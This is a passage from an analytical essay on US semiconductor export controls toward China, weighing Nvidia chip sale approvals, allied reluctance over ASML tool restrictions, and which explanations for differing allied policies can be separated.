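Administration officials argued that selling older chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and software, while a complete ban would give Huawei a protected home market and the money to compete with Nvidia abroad. Nvidia could spend the revenue on research, and its newest Blackwell chips remained off limits. Trump also said the policy would support American jobs and protect national security.

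This defence is compatible with strict controls on tools, because a country can sell its rival finished chips and still refuse to sell it the machines to make its own. If the aim is to keep China buying American chips, stopping ASML's sales becomes more important. The United States also still applies stricter rules to its own toolmakers than the Netherlands and Japan apply to theirs.

For an ally, though, the argument has two weaknesses. First, BIS justified the 2022 controls by warning that advanced chips would help China's armed forces, but it now accepts that licensing officials can identify Chinese buyers safe enough to receive some of them. The Dutch government could defend its own case-by-case licences for tools on the same grounds. Second, the approvals changed who bears the cost of the controls. Nvidia regained some of its Chinese business and the US Treasury was to receive a share,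 while members of Congress were asking ASML to give up more of its sales.

Washington may also trade the controls away. The United States reportedly loosened some of its chip restrictions in 2025 in return for Chinese minerals. An ally that tightened its own rules at American request could face Chinese retaliation and then see Washington make its own deal with Beijing. But in November 2026 BIS restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, and the House committee that approved the MATCH Act also approved a bill on AI chip sales.

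It is hard to find a decision that the approvals changed. The Dutch government was already reluctant to go further before 2025, and in the speech reported by Xinhua, Sjoerdsma opposed the MATCH Act on grounds of sovereignty, economic interests and security, without mentioning Nvidia or tariffs. Ministers may avoid both subjects in public for diplomatic reasons. The approvals have at least given them a better argument for refusing.

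### Which explanations can be separated

Legal power is the easiest explanation to isolate, because governments sometimes changed their policy under existing law, and South Korea changed its law but kept the same policy. The number of suppliers can explain much of the difference in membership, but its effect is harder to separate from that of cost, because the Netherlands is both the most important supplier for lithography and the one whose leading company would lose most.

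The effect of consultation is even harder to separate from that of the threat. Before the invasion of Ukraine, the same intelligence gave Washington a reason to consult and its allies a reason to agree. Kendler said that "necessity" had produced the collaboration and that a common purpose had perhaps let officials accomplish more than they otherwise would have. There is no comparable case in which an invasion was imminent and the United States did not consult its allies, or in which it agreed with them on broad controls against China before publishing its own.

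The tariffs and the chip approvals came too late to explain the original difference between the two cases. Their later effects are hard to separate because both began in 2025 under the same administration, and China greatly expanded its mineral controls that same year. A government that has become more cautious since then could be reacting to any of the three.
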